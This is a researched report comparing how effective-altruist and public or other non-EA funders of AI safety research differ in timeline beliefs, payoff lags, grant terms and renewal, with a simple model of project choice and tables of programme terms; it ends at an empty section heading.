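# Time horizons in AI safety funding: public and other non-EA programmes compared with effective-altruist grantmaking

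## The funders, and four meanings of "time horizon"

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because a system pursues aims its developers never intended. AI companies, governments and philanthropies each fund some of this work. Several of the philanthropies have their roots in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

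EA funders increasingly expect transformative AI to arrive within years rather than decades. The term means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its head of AI grantmaking writes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that "transformative AI may arrive soon", and reports shortening their own forecast, largely because AI systems have become more capable so quickly.

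A funder that expects transformative AI soon has a reason to prefer research that produces results quickly, since work that needs fifteen years will come too late if AI transforms the world in five. According to the argument this report tests, public science agencies and non-EA philanthropies are in less of a hurry, so their choices show what AI safety funding looks like when funders think they have time. The argument could be wrong in two ways. Beliefs about timing may not drive EA funders' choices, and the other funders may not expect transformative AI to arrive any later. Some may have no view about it at all.

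The value of AI safety work can depend on when the transition to advanced AI comes. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies this transition, uses recruitment as an example. Outreach to high-school and college students seems worth much less if the transition comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2035 or 2045. The companion piece, *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives an example of the opposite. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques look most valuable when time is short.

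But a funder's beliefs about timelines determine its portfolio (the projects it supports and the share of money each kind receives) less than these examples suggest. Forethought itself warns that funders sometimes lose something by postponing slow work until they know how much time they have. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda is worth having, because people could later direct AI systems to continue it. The head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, who expects short timelines, also thinks that "most of our work is worth doing even under long timelines".

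The question matters to researchers as well as to funders. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complains that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition" in AI safety. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, was less sure that ambition deserved more reward. He replied that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer how AI models work, had probably been bad for the field overall because of what its researchers could have done instead. Neither argument is about when transformative AI will arrive. People in this debate tend to conflate ambition, patience and long timelines, so a test of the claim has to distinguish them.

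### Four things that "horizon" can mean

When someone calls a funder "long-horizon", they may be talking about any of four quantities.

Timeline belief is a funder's probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives. A funder who sees an even chance of arrival by 2030 also sees an even chance that it arrives later or never, and can sensibly fund work aimed at both possibilities. Coefficient Giving has organised itself roughly this way. A team that Claire Zabel launched in 2025 plans for arrival within the next few years, while the other AI teams hedge across different timelines.

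Payoff lag is the time between when research is funded and when it becomes useful for safety. It is a property of the research, so the same funder will usually support projects with very different lags.

Grant term is the length of time a grant covers. It can differ from the payoff lag, because a funder can support a twenty-year line of work through two-year renewals, or pay for five years of work whose first results are useful in six months.

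The institutional clock is the set of deadlines that come from a funder's own rules, such as budget years or fixed staff terms, regardless of what anyone there believes about AI. These deadlines are unusually visible at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Under the UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, ministers cannot dissolve the agency until ten years after the Act passed, and its chief executive serves a fixed term of at most five years, with no more than two appointments. The government justified the ten years by saying that "ambitious, high-risk research requires patience", according to Times Higher Education's *Ministers give 'high-risk' science funder 10 years to prove worth* (2021). That reason applies to science in general and doesn't depend on any view about transformative AI.

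A funder's time horizon can be short in some of these senses and long in others. Suppose the trustees of an invented funder, the Larch Foundation, put a 60% chance on transformative AI before 2032. They give a mathematician $100,000 to work on a theory of how learning systems acquire goals, which she expects to be useful in practice in about fifteen years. The foundation's lawyers insist on annual review, so the grant runs for twelve months. The founder's will requires the trustees to spend the whole endowment by 2045. Larch therefore has a short timeline belief, a long payoff lag, a short grant term and a long institutional clock.

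This isn't irrational, because the trustees still see a 40% chance that the mathematician has until 2032 or longer, and they may agree with Nesov that AI systems could finish what she starts. But an outsider who saw only the list of awards would think Larch was a patient institution with long timelines, while one who saw only the grant letter would probably think the opposite. If the trustees lowered the 60% to 10%, the will, the lawyers' rule and the mathematician's estimate would stay the same. The trustees might give her more money, or they might change nothing.

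How quickly a funder makes grants is an equally poor guide to its beliefs about AI timelines. Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for moving quickly now, and only one concerns the arrival of transformative AI. The other is that its staff expect a lot of new philanthropic money, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it well. A funder with very long AI timelines could hurry for that reason alone.

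### The funders

Coefficient Giving began in 2011, when Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, asked the charity evaluator GiveWell for advice on running their new foundation, Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, their joint project with GiveWell became Open Philanthropy in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and took its present name in November 2025. It also funds global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. Its AI giving has grown quickly, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and field-building.

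The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller EA funder, runs grant rounds in which panels of recommenders that change each round advise on how to give away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It estimates that its 2026 rounds will distribute between $20 million and $40 million, some of it for climate change and animal welfare. Each round takes six to eight months, which gives the fund its own institutional timetable.

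The Long-Term Future Fund made many small grants to individuals and new projects. Its parent, EA Funds, reports more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each. The fund's managers closed it in 2026, and EA Funds replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund. "Long-term" in the old name referred to longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter a great deal, not to slow research. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes a fund whose stated remit was broadly longtermist but whose work had come to be mostly about AI risk. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* promises money that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure", typically in grants of $10,000 to $150,000.

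The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, funds basic research across most of the sciences and engineering, largely at universities. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the Department of Defense, funds ambitious technology projects. In *UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gets the green light*, the law firm Marks & Clerk describes DARPA as "credited with inventing the internet and GPS".

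ARIA is a similar British agency. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) list the features that ministers wanted to copy from the American model: programme managers with wide freedom over spending, goals that may take years to reach, and acceptance that most of those goals will fail. The government planned to put £800 million into the agency. ARIA's AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million and works on formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification).

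The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a separate government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and on controlling systems that may not be aligned. The government announced the project with £15 million, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* in Transformer, a news publication that discloses Open Philanthropy as its main funder.

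Schmidt Sciences is the science philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy. *Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders from March 2026, lists two of Schmidt Sciences' programmes. The Science of Trustworthy AI offers grants of up to $5 million for technical research on the risks of the most capable systems. The other is a pilot on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in language models.

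### Why the line between EA and non-EA is blurred

In this report, an EA funder is one whose AI safety giving grew out of effective altruism. Coefficient Giving qualifies because its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, who The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported were organising Good Ventures "to adopt the principles of effective altruism". EA and non-EA funders still overlap in their money, people and ideas.

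Public agencies and EA grantmakers sometimes co-fund work, meaning that they pay into the same programme. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme, which the agency has since archived, was a partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Anyone who counts its awards as the choices of a public agency with a long horizon has to account for the EA involvement.

People also move between public programmes and EA-funded organisations. Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began. He now leads Resolution, a new alignment research organisation for which Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever. Nora Ammann, who directs Safeguarded AI, has spent nearly a decade "working on making transformative AI go well", according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. When an agency gives its programme managers wide freedom, the beliefs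 about timelines behind a programme may well be those of one or two people. They may have formed those beliefs by reading and talking to the same people as their counterparts at EA funders.

The non-EA funders are also not independent of one another. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA both belong to the coalition behind AISI's Alignment Project, along with the AI company Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. If three funders make the same choice inside one joint programme, that is closer to one observation than to three. The EA funders have the same problem. Tallinn and Moskovitz are both funding the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which funders choose whose evaluations to follow and split the cost of projects that several of them want. Coefficient Giving has also become harder to classify. According to its *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its staff worked for most of its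 history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" and now increasingly serve other donors, who may not share the founders' outlook.

### What a natural experiment would require

Researchers can't randomly assign a belief in short timelines to half of a large group of funders and compare what each half funds, which would be the direct way to learn how such beliefs affect a portfolio. The usual substitute is a natural experiment, a difference that no researcher designed but that still lets researchers estimate a causal effect.

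American shipping provides a recent example. For over a century, the Jones Act has allowed only American ships to carry goods between US ports. Past waivers were mostly short and confined to a single port, so analysts had little chance to observe the same trade without the Act. In March 2026, after war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a very broad waiver for petroleum products took effect, and it lasted long enough for foreign carriers to respond. Balsa Research, a group that campaigns to reform the Act, tracked all 93 eligible American vessels for two months in late 2025 and again during the waiver. In a fundraising letter included in Zvi's *Giving Tuesday* (2026), Balsa reports that the American ships stayed fully employed even as dozens of foreign tankers entered the trade. It concludes that the Act had been suppressing a large demand for shipping.

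That may be right, but the war that led to the waiver also disrupted the oil trade, and could have raised demand for domestic shipping even without the waiver. A factor like this that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome is called a confounder. A natural experiment is only as convincing as the argument that it has no large confounders.

AI safety funding would offer a natural experiment only if timeline beliefs differed for reasons unrelated to everything else that shapes a portfolio. This could happen if two funders had the same mission, legal powers and pool of applicants, but only one happened to come across a persuasive forecast. It could also happen if a single funder changed its belief on a known date, kept records of its grants before and after, and could be compared with a similar funder whose belief stayed the same. In both cases a researcher would need to know what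 the funders believed, and science agencies do not usually publish probability distributions over when transformative AI will arrive.

NSF and Coefficient Giving are a poor comparison because a federal agency and a private philanthropy differ in law, mission and applicants, quite apart from AI. ARIA is a more promising case because it redirected Safeguarded AI after AI progressed faster than it had projected.

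### The kinds of evidence available

Without a clean experiment, we have to judge the claim on several weaker kinds of evidence. A simple mathematical model can show how much a longer timeline should change a portfolio, given assumptions about how long funded work takes to produce results, but real funders may behave differently. Grant terms are easy to find and compare, but they are also where institutional schedules are likely to matter most, so a long grant is weak evidence that the funder believes timelines are long.

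Calls for research proposals show what a funder wanted, while award lists show what it funded after seeing who applied. The two can differ because a funder can't support work that nobody proposes. ARIA's record lets us compare one programme with an earlier version of itself, which holds a good deal constant, but it is a single case.

The history of alignment techniques can provide measured payoff lags instead of guesses, but only for techniques that people ended up using. This biases the evidence by leaving out slow projects that came to nothing. Studies of grant length in other sciences can sometimes establish causation, but only for the effect of the grant term, and the scientists who held those grants were not working against the possible arrival of transformative AI.

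## What a longer timeline should change, in theory

How much a longer timeline should change a funder's portfolio depends on how long slow research takes, how much more it is worth than quicker work, and what other funders already support. A simple model shows how these factors combine.

### A model with two projects

Suppose a research project is worth V to safety if it pays off before transformative AI arrives, and nothing if it pays off afterwards. Let L be the number of years until the project pays off, and T the number of years until transformative AI arrives. The project's expected value is V × P(T > L), where P(T > L) is the probability that it pays off in time.

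The probability depends on the funder's timeline belief. The simplest belief to work with is a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of transformative AI arriving in the next twelve months stays the same for as long as it hasn't arrived. This belief is fully described by its median m, the number of years within which the funder sees an even chance of arrival. The probability is then P(T > L) = 2^(−L/m). A median of 3 years means a 21% chance of arrival each year, and a median of 15 years means about 4.5%.

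Suppose two projects cost the same. Project A tests an existing safety technique and is worth 1 after one year. Project B develops a mathematical theory and is worth 4 after eight years. A funder with a 3-year median scores A at 0.79 and B at 0.63, so it prefers A. A funder with a 15-year median scores A at 0.95 and B at 2.76, so it prefers B. The preference flips at a median of 3.5 years.

That flip point is B's extra lag divided by the number of doublings it takes to get from A's value to B's. B takes seven years longer and is worth four times as much, which is two doublings, so the preference flips at 3.5 years. If B were worth only twice as much as A, it would flip at seven years, and if B were worth 16 times as much, it would flip at 1.75. Nobody can measure these values in advance, so two funders who both have a 5-year median could easily choose different projects because one of them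 thinks more highly of theory.

Doubts about the quick project matter just as much. If A is worth 0.7 instead of 1, B wins even at a 3-year median. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* covers the extreme case, in which a researcher is convinced that no near-term approach can reduce the risk. That researcher should work on long-term projects however soon AI is coming, because near-term projects are worth nothing by assumption.

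The model is crude. Many projects produce something useful before they finish, and some remain useful after transformative AI arrives. The hazard may also change over time. Someone who thinks current methods will either succeed by 2030 or stall would assume a high hazard until 2030 and a low one afterwards, which gives slow projects a better chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives than the median alone suggests.

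### If AI speeds up the research

The example so far assumes that B takes eight years regardless of progress in AI. But the progress that brings transformative AI closer may also speed up research. If AI cuts B's lag to four years, B scores 1.59 at a 3-year median, twice A's score. A funder with short timelines can therefore rationally back theory. Nesov makes this argument for unfinished research agendas, and Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, is betting on automated theory.

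At a 3-year median, the funder needs to see only a 17% chance that AI will halve the lag for B to match A. The disagreement is about whether even a 17% chance is plausible.

Several people who replied to Nesov had doubts. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that AI systems will only continue an agenda if someone directs them to or they choose to. He expected the leaders of AI companies to make many of these decisions, so AI systems may not continue an agenda those leaders don't respect. The commenter johnswentworth replied that companies will probably keep selling access to nearly their best models, which outside researchers could use as they liked. Lucas Teixeira thought the companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research once automation worked.

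Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, agreed that half a theory is better than none, but guessed that short timelines make such work about ten times less useful. That would reduce B's score to 0.4, about half of A's. He also worried that a mistaken theory could mislead later AI researchers.

Automation also speeds up some kinds of slow work more than others. AI might find a proof in a week that would take a mathematician years, but a school pupil would still take years to reach the age for a research job.

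### Uncertainty and mixed portfolios

Suppose a funder gives equal weight to a median of 3 years and one of 15. A then scores 0.87 on average and B scores 1.70. The funder would have to be about 92% sure of the shorter median before A scored higher, because B scores only 0.16 less than A if timelines turn out to be short, but 1.81 more if they turn out to be long.

This is still an argument for putting everything into B. Uncertainty favours a mixed portfolio only if each approach has diminishing returns, so that the first million dollars does more good than the tenth. A convenient assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending on an approach adds the same amount of value. The return on the next dollar is then the approach's score divided by what it has already received. A funder does best when those returns are equal across approaches, which means dividing its money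 in proportion to the scores.

| Funder's belief | Score of A | Score of B | Share of money for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 3 years | 0.79 | 0.63 | 44% |
| Median of 3 years, and AI halves B's lag | 0.79 | 1.59 | 67% |
| Equal weight on medians of 3 and 15 years | 0.87 | 1.70 | 66% |
| Median of 15 years | 0.95 | 2.76 | 74% |
| No thought of transformative AI | 1 | 4 | 80% |

The last row is for a funder that has never considered the question. It behaves as if transformative AI will never arrive, so it doesn't discount either project.

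The only funder that stands out is the one in the top row, which has short timelines and doesn't expect AI to speed up research. The other shares are between 66% and 80%. People disagree about which real projects are slow and what they are worth, so it would be very hard to tell from actual grants whether a funder has a 15-year median or no view about AI.

### Funders that fill gaps

These shares describe how a funder would like the whole field to spend its money. A funder that controls only part of the money should look at how the others have spent the rest.

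Suppose the field will spend $100 million on the two approaches. Other funders have already put $70 million into A and $10 million into B, and one funder has the remaining $20 million. That funder would like B to receive $44 million in total if its median timeline is 3 years, and $74 million if it is 15 years. In both cases it gives all its money to B. An outsider who saw its grants could tell that the other funders had neglected B, but would learn almost nothing about its timelines.

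Economists have known for some time that funders sort themselves in this way. Trammell (2021) explains in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* that even people with fairly similar preferences typically fund almost entirely separate sets of projects. He extends the result to spending over time, using two funders who pay for the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything up to some date and the patient one pays for everything after it. The impatient funder has an advantage because it can spend freely early on and leave the patient one to provide for later.

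The funders in Trammell's model differ in how much they care about the future, not in what they expect from AI. But a constant hazard works like a discount rate, about 23% a year for a median timeline of 3 years and 5% for one of 15 years, so disagreement about timelines should have a similar effect. If so, the most patient funders may be saving their money instead of funding slow research, which would leave them out of the award lists that outsiders study.

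### Earlier work on timing

People concerned about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) were debating when to do research well before today's short timelines. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord argued that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, so early research can easily address the wrong problem or duplicate what others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

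Other kinds of work are more valuable early. Ord gave three examples: working out which direction to take, improving people's skills and organisations, and building a movement that will supply more labour later. He thought some of this work could plausibly be worth ten times as much early on. He also considered serial depth, his term for the need to finish one stage of research before starting the next. This is the consideration closest to payoff lag, and the one he was least certain about. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

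Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. For timelines that long, he mainly advised building capacity first and leaving most technical research until later, except research that would show whether the risk was real or give the field academic credibility. Long timelines would therefore lead patient funders to support slow technical research only if that research can't wait.

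His argument also complicates the case for automation. He noted that later tools might make research easier, and if AI will one day halve the time that B takes, a funder could wait for it. Nesov would answer that people have to do some of the work early so that they know where to direct the AI. Ord's more recent view, according to a summary of his interview with Robert Wiblin, is that broad uncertainty about timelines calls for a balanced portfolio, although work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected.

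*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) focuses on neglect. It compares work for a world where human-level AI comes "soon", within 20 years, with work for one where it comes in 20 to 70 years. Far more people will have a chance to work on the problem if AI comes late. If it comes soon, only the people working now can help, so each of them makes up a larger share of the total effort.

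To turn this into numbers he assumed logarithmic returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly in step with the logarithm of the resources spent. An extra unit of work is then worth 1/x, where x is all the work that the problem will ever receive before people need the solution. The value of work for the soon scenario, relative to work for the later one, is the product of three ratios:

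- how likely the soon scenario is compared with the later one
- how relevant present work is to the soon scenario compared with the later one
- how much total work the later scenario will receive compared with the soon one

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and used the medians, 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so by this estimate work for the soon scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely. A second model assumed that work on a problem attracts more work in future, and counted only that effect. In that model, work for the later scenario was about one and a half times as valuable.

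The estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest for each ratio in Cotton-Barratt's first model gives 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 153. He accepted that switching from one colleague's numbers to another's could reverse the conclusion, and warned that returns might diminish at a different rate than he assumed. Still, by his reasoning, a funder's support for quick work doesn't imply that it expects short timelines. It may well think they are unlikely, but that few others are preparing for them.

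Forethought adds that which scenarios to prepare for depends on what someone has to offer. An experienced researcher can start work immediately, and so may do the most good by preparing for automated AI research by 2027. A funder with billions of dollars can't spend them well that quickly, because new organisations have to hire and train people first. Forethought therefore suggests that funders trying to prevent an AI takeover should concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. These are rough judgements, but they mean that a funder and a researcher with the same timelines may reasonably prepare for different scenarios.

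The most elaborate model, from Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), is about how fast to spend. It assumes that one funder controls all the money the EA community had set aside for risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Each year the funder spends some of the money on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence accumulate, with diminishing returns to each year's spending, and both gradually lose relevance. Together they determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. Extra preparation raises the chance of success a little at first, then a lot, then a little again (an S-shaped curve). A computer searches for the spending schedule that gives the best overall chance of success.

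The table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year up to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI median of 2030 | AGI median of 2040 | AGI median of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

All of these rates were higher than the 3% or less that Cook and Corlouer thought the community was spending. They also tested whether funders should bet on long timelines because the near future looks hopeless. Saving money for that reason made sense only occasionally, for example when success was unlikely at first but the funder could reach the steep part of the curve within a few decades.

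In the model, timelines change how fast the funder spends, but the split between research and influence stays close to half and half in every case. The model can't show whether a patient funder should prefer slower projects, because it has only one kind of research and spending on it adds to the stock immediately.

It also has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook, who chose the values, wrote that he had "spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". One input was the community's wealth, which included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after publication. Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest weakness was leaving out research funded by others, especially when timelines are long. That omission is serious in any comparison with public agencies, because they are among those other funders.

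### What the model predicts about real portfolios

Taken together, the payoff-lag model and its complications give seven predictions to compare with what funders actually do.

1. If two funders are otherwise alike, the one with longer timelines should put more of its money into slow research, but both should support some of each kind. Timeline beliefs alone don't explain a portfolio that is all quick or all slow.

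2. The difference should be greatest for the slowest work. Moving the median from 3 years to 15 raises the value of a one-year project by a factor of 1.2, an eight-year project by 4.4 and a twenty-year project by 40.

3. A funder with short timelines that expects AI to speed up research should still support theory, but give little to slow work that AI can't hurry, such as outreach in schools. A funder with long timelines has reason to support both.

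4. When a funder's timelines shorten, its new grants should move towards work that pays off quickly or that AI can speed up. If its grants change because other funders have arrived or left, it is probably filling gaps.

5. Funders with short timelines should spend their savings faster. This applies only to those that are able to save, which excludes an agency that has to spend its budget within the year.

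6. Funders with no view about transformative AI should look much like funders with long timelines. Telling them apart requires evidence of what they believed, because their awards won't show it.

7. Grant terms needn't follow timelines at all. A funder may offer long grants for unrelated reasons, such as the one in the economist Gustavo Manso's model of incentives, where tolerating early failure encourages people to explore.

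## Grant length, size and renewal across the funders

NSF has offered AI safety grants lasting up to four years. AISI, also a public body, recommended only four to six months for the projects it funded directly. Whether governments give longer grants than EA funders therefore depends heavily on which programmes we compare.

### Terms from the funders' own documents

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, set out its usual terms in two calls for proposals. Its *Request for proposals* on AI governance puts a typical first grant at $200,000 to $2 million a year for one to two years. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) on technical safety research gives a range of $50,000 to $5 million, with single projects typically lasting six months to two years. The funder also invited proposals for larger projects, such as a new professor's lab or a new research institute, but set no term for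 those.

AISI's terms come from *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AISI, 2025), which answers applicants' questions. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asks American universities for information to help plan a programme that DARPA is coordinating with NSF. It is not a formal call, so its terms may change. Schmidt Sciences set out its terms in a 2026 call for the Science of Trustworthy AI. Its separate interpretability pilot also allowed one to three years, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million, according to Effective Altruism's *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*.

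| Programme | Longest term | Size of grant | Renewal | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 3 years, or 4 for larger projects | Up to $800,000, or up to $1.5 million for larger projects | No deadlines after January 2024 | US universities and non-profits |
| DARPA, AI Forge (planned) | 1 year | $750,000 to $3 million or higher | Not stated | US universities |
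| UK AISI, Alignment Project | 24 months recommended, or 4 to 6 months if AISI pays directly | £50,000 to £1 million, possibly more | Extra money possible but not guaranteed | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country |
| ARIA, theory | About 15 months, to September 2025 | Up to £3.5 million across 10 to 16 projects | New proposal needed for a second year | Individuals and teams |
| ARIA, software | 27 or 30 months | £14.2 million across 3 to 6 teams | Review after 12 months | Mainly teams doing most of the work in the UK |
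| Schmidt Sciences, Science of Trustworthy AI | 3 years | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more | Not stated | Researchers, universities, laboratories and non-profits in any country |
| Open Philanthropy, AI governance | Typically 1 to 2 years for a first grant | Typically $200,000 to $2 million a year | Considers renewal, possibly for more money | Anyone |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety | Typically 6 months to 2 years for a single project | $50,000 to $5 million | Not stated | Researchers, including graduate students |

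NSF and Schmidt Sciences state a maximum grant length, AISI recommends a range, and Open Philanthropy describes a typical length. Comparing NSF's maximum with Open Philanthropy's typical length may make NSF's grants look longer than they were, because some researchers may have asked for less than the maximum.

The funders also had different applicants in mind, which explains some of the difference in grant length. NSF would fund only US universities and non-profits, and a university lab often needs to support a doctoral student for several years. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund a graduate student who just needed more computing power, a need that might last only a few months.

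### What the size of a grant leaves out

Grants of different lengths are easier to compare by how much they provide per year. NSF's larger grants come to at most $375,000 a year if they run for the full four years, while a $3 million AI Forge project would spend eight times that in its single year. The AI Forge budget could pay for a large team or a lot of computing power, whereas the NSF grant suits a professor with a few students.

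Indirect costs, the charges that universities add for buildings and administration, make the totals harder to compare. NSF set no special limit on them, while Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy cap them at 10%. If a university adds 50% to the direct cost of research, an $800,000 grant pays for about $533,000 of research, compared with about $727,000 under a 10% cap. The totals also leave out the access Schmidt Sciences offers to its own computers and software engineers, and the cloud computing AISI offers.

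A programme's limits are also a poor guide to its average grant. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round gave over £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000, which is less than half the usual maximum. Among EA funders, Open Philanthropy preferred to leave governance projects costing under $200,000 a year to others. The smallest EA grants therefore tend to come from funders not in the table, such as the Transformative AI Fund.

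### Short grants for theory

ARIA gave theory projects much shorter grants than software projects, although we would expect theory to get the longest grants if grant length depended on how long work takes to become useful. ARIA planned to support 10 to 16 theory projects, averaging £220,000 to £350,000 each, and would not commit money to them beyond September 2025. Applications closed in late May 2024, so a project could last about 15 months at most. The teams writing software to put the theory into practice had 27 or 30 months and an average of £2.4 million to £4.7 million each.

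In its plan for the theory work, ARIA gave a reason for the 15-month term that has nothing to do with AI timelines. It wanted mathematicians to explore many problems in the first year and then concentrate on a single solution in the second, which had a smaller budget of £1.9 million. Researchers who wanted to continue would have to submit a new proposal, and newcomers could apply too. The term therefore reflects how soon ARIA wanted to choose between approaches, and is a poor guide to how long it thought the theory would take.

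A team with a 30-month software grant could rely on only the first year of funding. ARIA planned to review every team after 12 months and close down projects that had no viable way forward.

Other parts of the programme had different timetables. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists up to 18 months for research on how society should use and govern the technology. In its latest call, on cybersecurity, ARIA has teams work in eight-week cycles, though a project can presumably include several. ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for machine learning research. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, then cancelled that part of the programme.

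### Hiring for a project that lasts a few months

A short grant is hardest on researchers who don't yet have a team. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* scheduled decisions for between 5 and 19 November 2025. Successful applicants then had two weeks to sign the funding agreement and would ideally start within another two, so someone who heard on 19 November would ideally have started by 17 December.

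Several applicants raised the problem of recruiting staff in time. One asked whether to budget for postdoctoral researchers, who take time to recruit, or only for the time of the academic leading the project. Another pointed out that the start date left no time to recruit anyone, so any delay would reduce the time left on the grant. That applicant believed projects would last 4 to 18 months, although AISI generally recommended 6 to 24. Someone also asked whether new faculty members who were still hiring could start late.

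Applicants to UK AISI could include recruitment in their timetable or ask for a later start, and AISI would not reject a strong proposal solely because it involved hiring. It would pay for a doctoral student's work on the project, but did not intend to cover a full four-year PhD. It would not pay for training, because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. The funding agreement was with the university, so it would end if the researcher moved to another.

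These terms suit an established group that can switch to a new problem straight away, but they don't show that AISI wanted research with near-term benefits. When one applicant asked how the selection board would balance immediate impact against longer-term effects, AISI replied that it would consider both and favour neither.

### Budget years

AISI's answers don't explain why the projects it paid for directly were so much shorter than the others. One likely reason is the government's financial year, which ends on 31 March. A four-month project that started on 1 December would finish that day. AISI paid monthly in arrears, so payment for work done after March would probably have to come out of the next year's budget. It also told applicants it might allow a March 2026 start if they needed to align their project with a later financial year.

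Contracts Finder (2025), a government listing of public contracts, provides a further hint. Its notice for AISI's earlier Challenge Fund gives 1 April 2026, the first day of the next financial year, as both the start and the end of the contract, though this may just be a placeholder. The financial year also doesn't fully explain the Alignment Project's terms, since a six-month project starting in December would run until the end of May.

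Funders with annual budgets can still make multi-year grants. NSF had $10 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in each of two financial years. At each deadline, it planned to award up to five grants of up to $800,000 and up to four of up to $1.5 million. All nine grants at full size would cost $10 million, so NSF apparently meant to pay for three or four years of research from a single year's budget.

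When a funder must spend its money within the year, theorists are likely to suffer more than experimenters. Experimental teams can often get results sooner by buying more computing power, but a mathematician mainly needs a salary and cannot finish two years' work by the deadline, however large the grant.

### What renewal can do

Short grants could fund even the eight-year theory project from the earlier model if they were renewed enough times. The chance that its researcher is funded for all eight years depends on how long each grant lasts and how likely each renewal is.

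| Chance of each renewal | One-year grants | Two-year grants | Four-year grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| 75% | 13% | 42% | 75% |
| 90% | 48% | 73% | 90% |

Two-year grants with a 90% chance of renewal are nearly as good for this researcher as four-year grants with a 75% chance. A four-year grant that the funder will never renew covers only half the project. Researchers who won grants from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems are in this position because NSF has archived the programme, although they can still look for money elsewhere.

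Renewal rates would therefore be a better measure of a funder's patience than grant length, but none of the calls gives a renewal rate. Open Philanthropy comes closest to describing a renewal policy. After a first grant, it considers renewal, possibly on a larger scale, and it may add money early if a project is clearly succeeding.

Coefficient Giving had supported Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, for four years before recommending a three-year renewal in 2026. The renewal is worth $68 million, more than twice the total for the previous four years. But Epoch is a grantee whose work the funder likes and wants to expand, so we can't infer from its history how often Coefficient Giving turns down organisations that ask for more.

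Researchers who plan around a second round of funding are taking a risk. In March 2026, UK AISI expected to reopen applications to the Alignment Project that summer, according to its *Our priority research areas*. By August, it still expected to offer other academic grants but thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so a researcher who finished a six-month project that summer could not simply apply to the next round.

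The formal rules can also be misleading. A tender notice for ARIA's theory projects rules out renewals but allows ARIA to add money, work and time to existing contracts, so a researcher could receive another year of funding without an official renewal. Another notice, on the government procurement site Find a Tender, gives 15 months and no renewal for one of the programme's calls. A comparison based only on stated rules would classify both as non-renewable.

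### Coefficient Giving's larger grants

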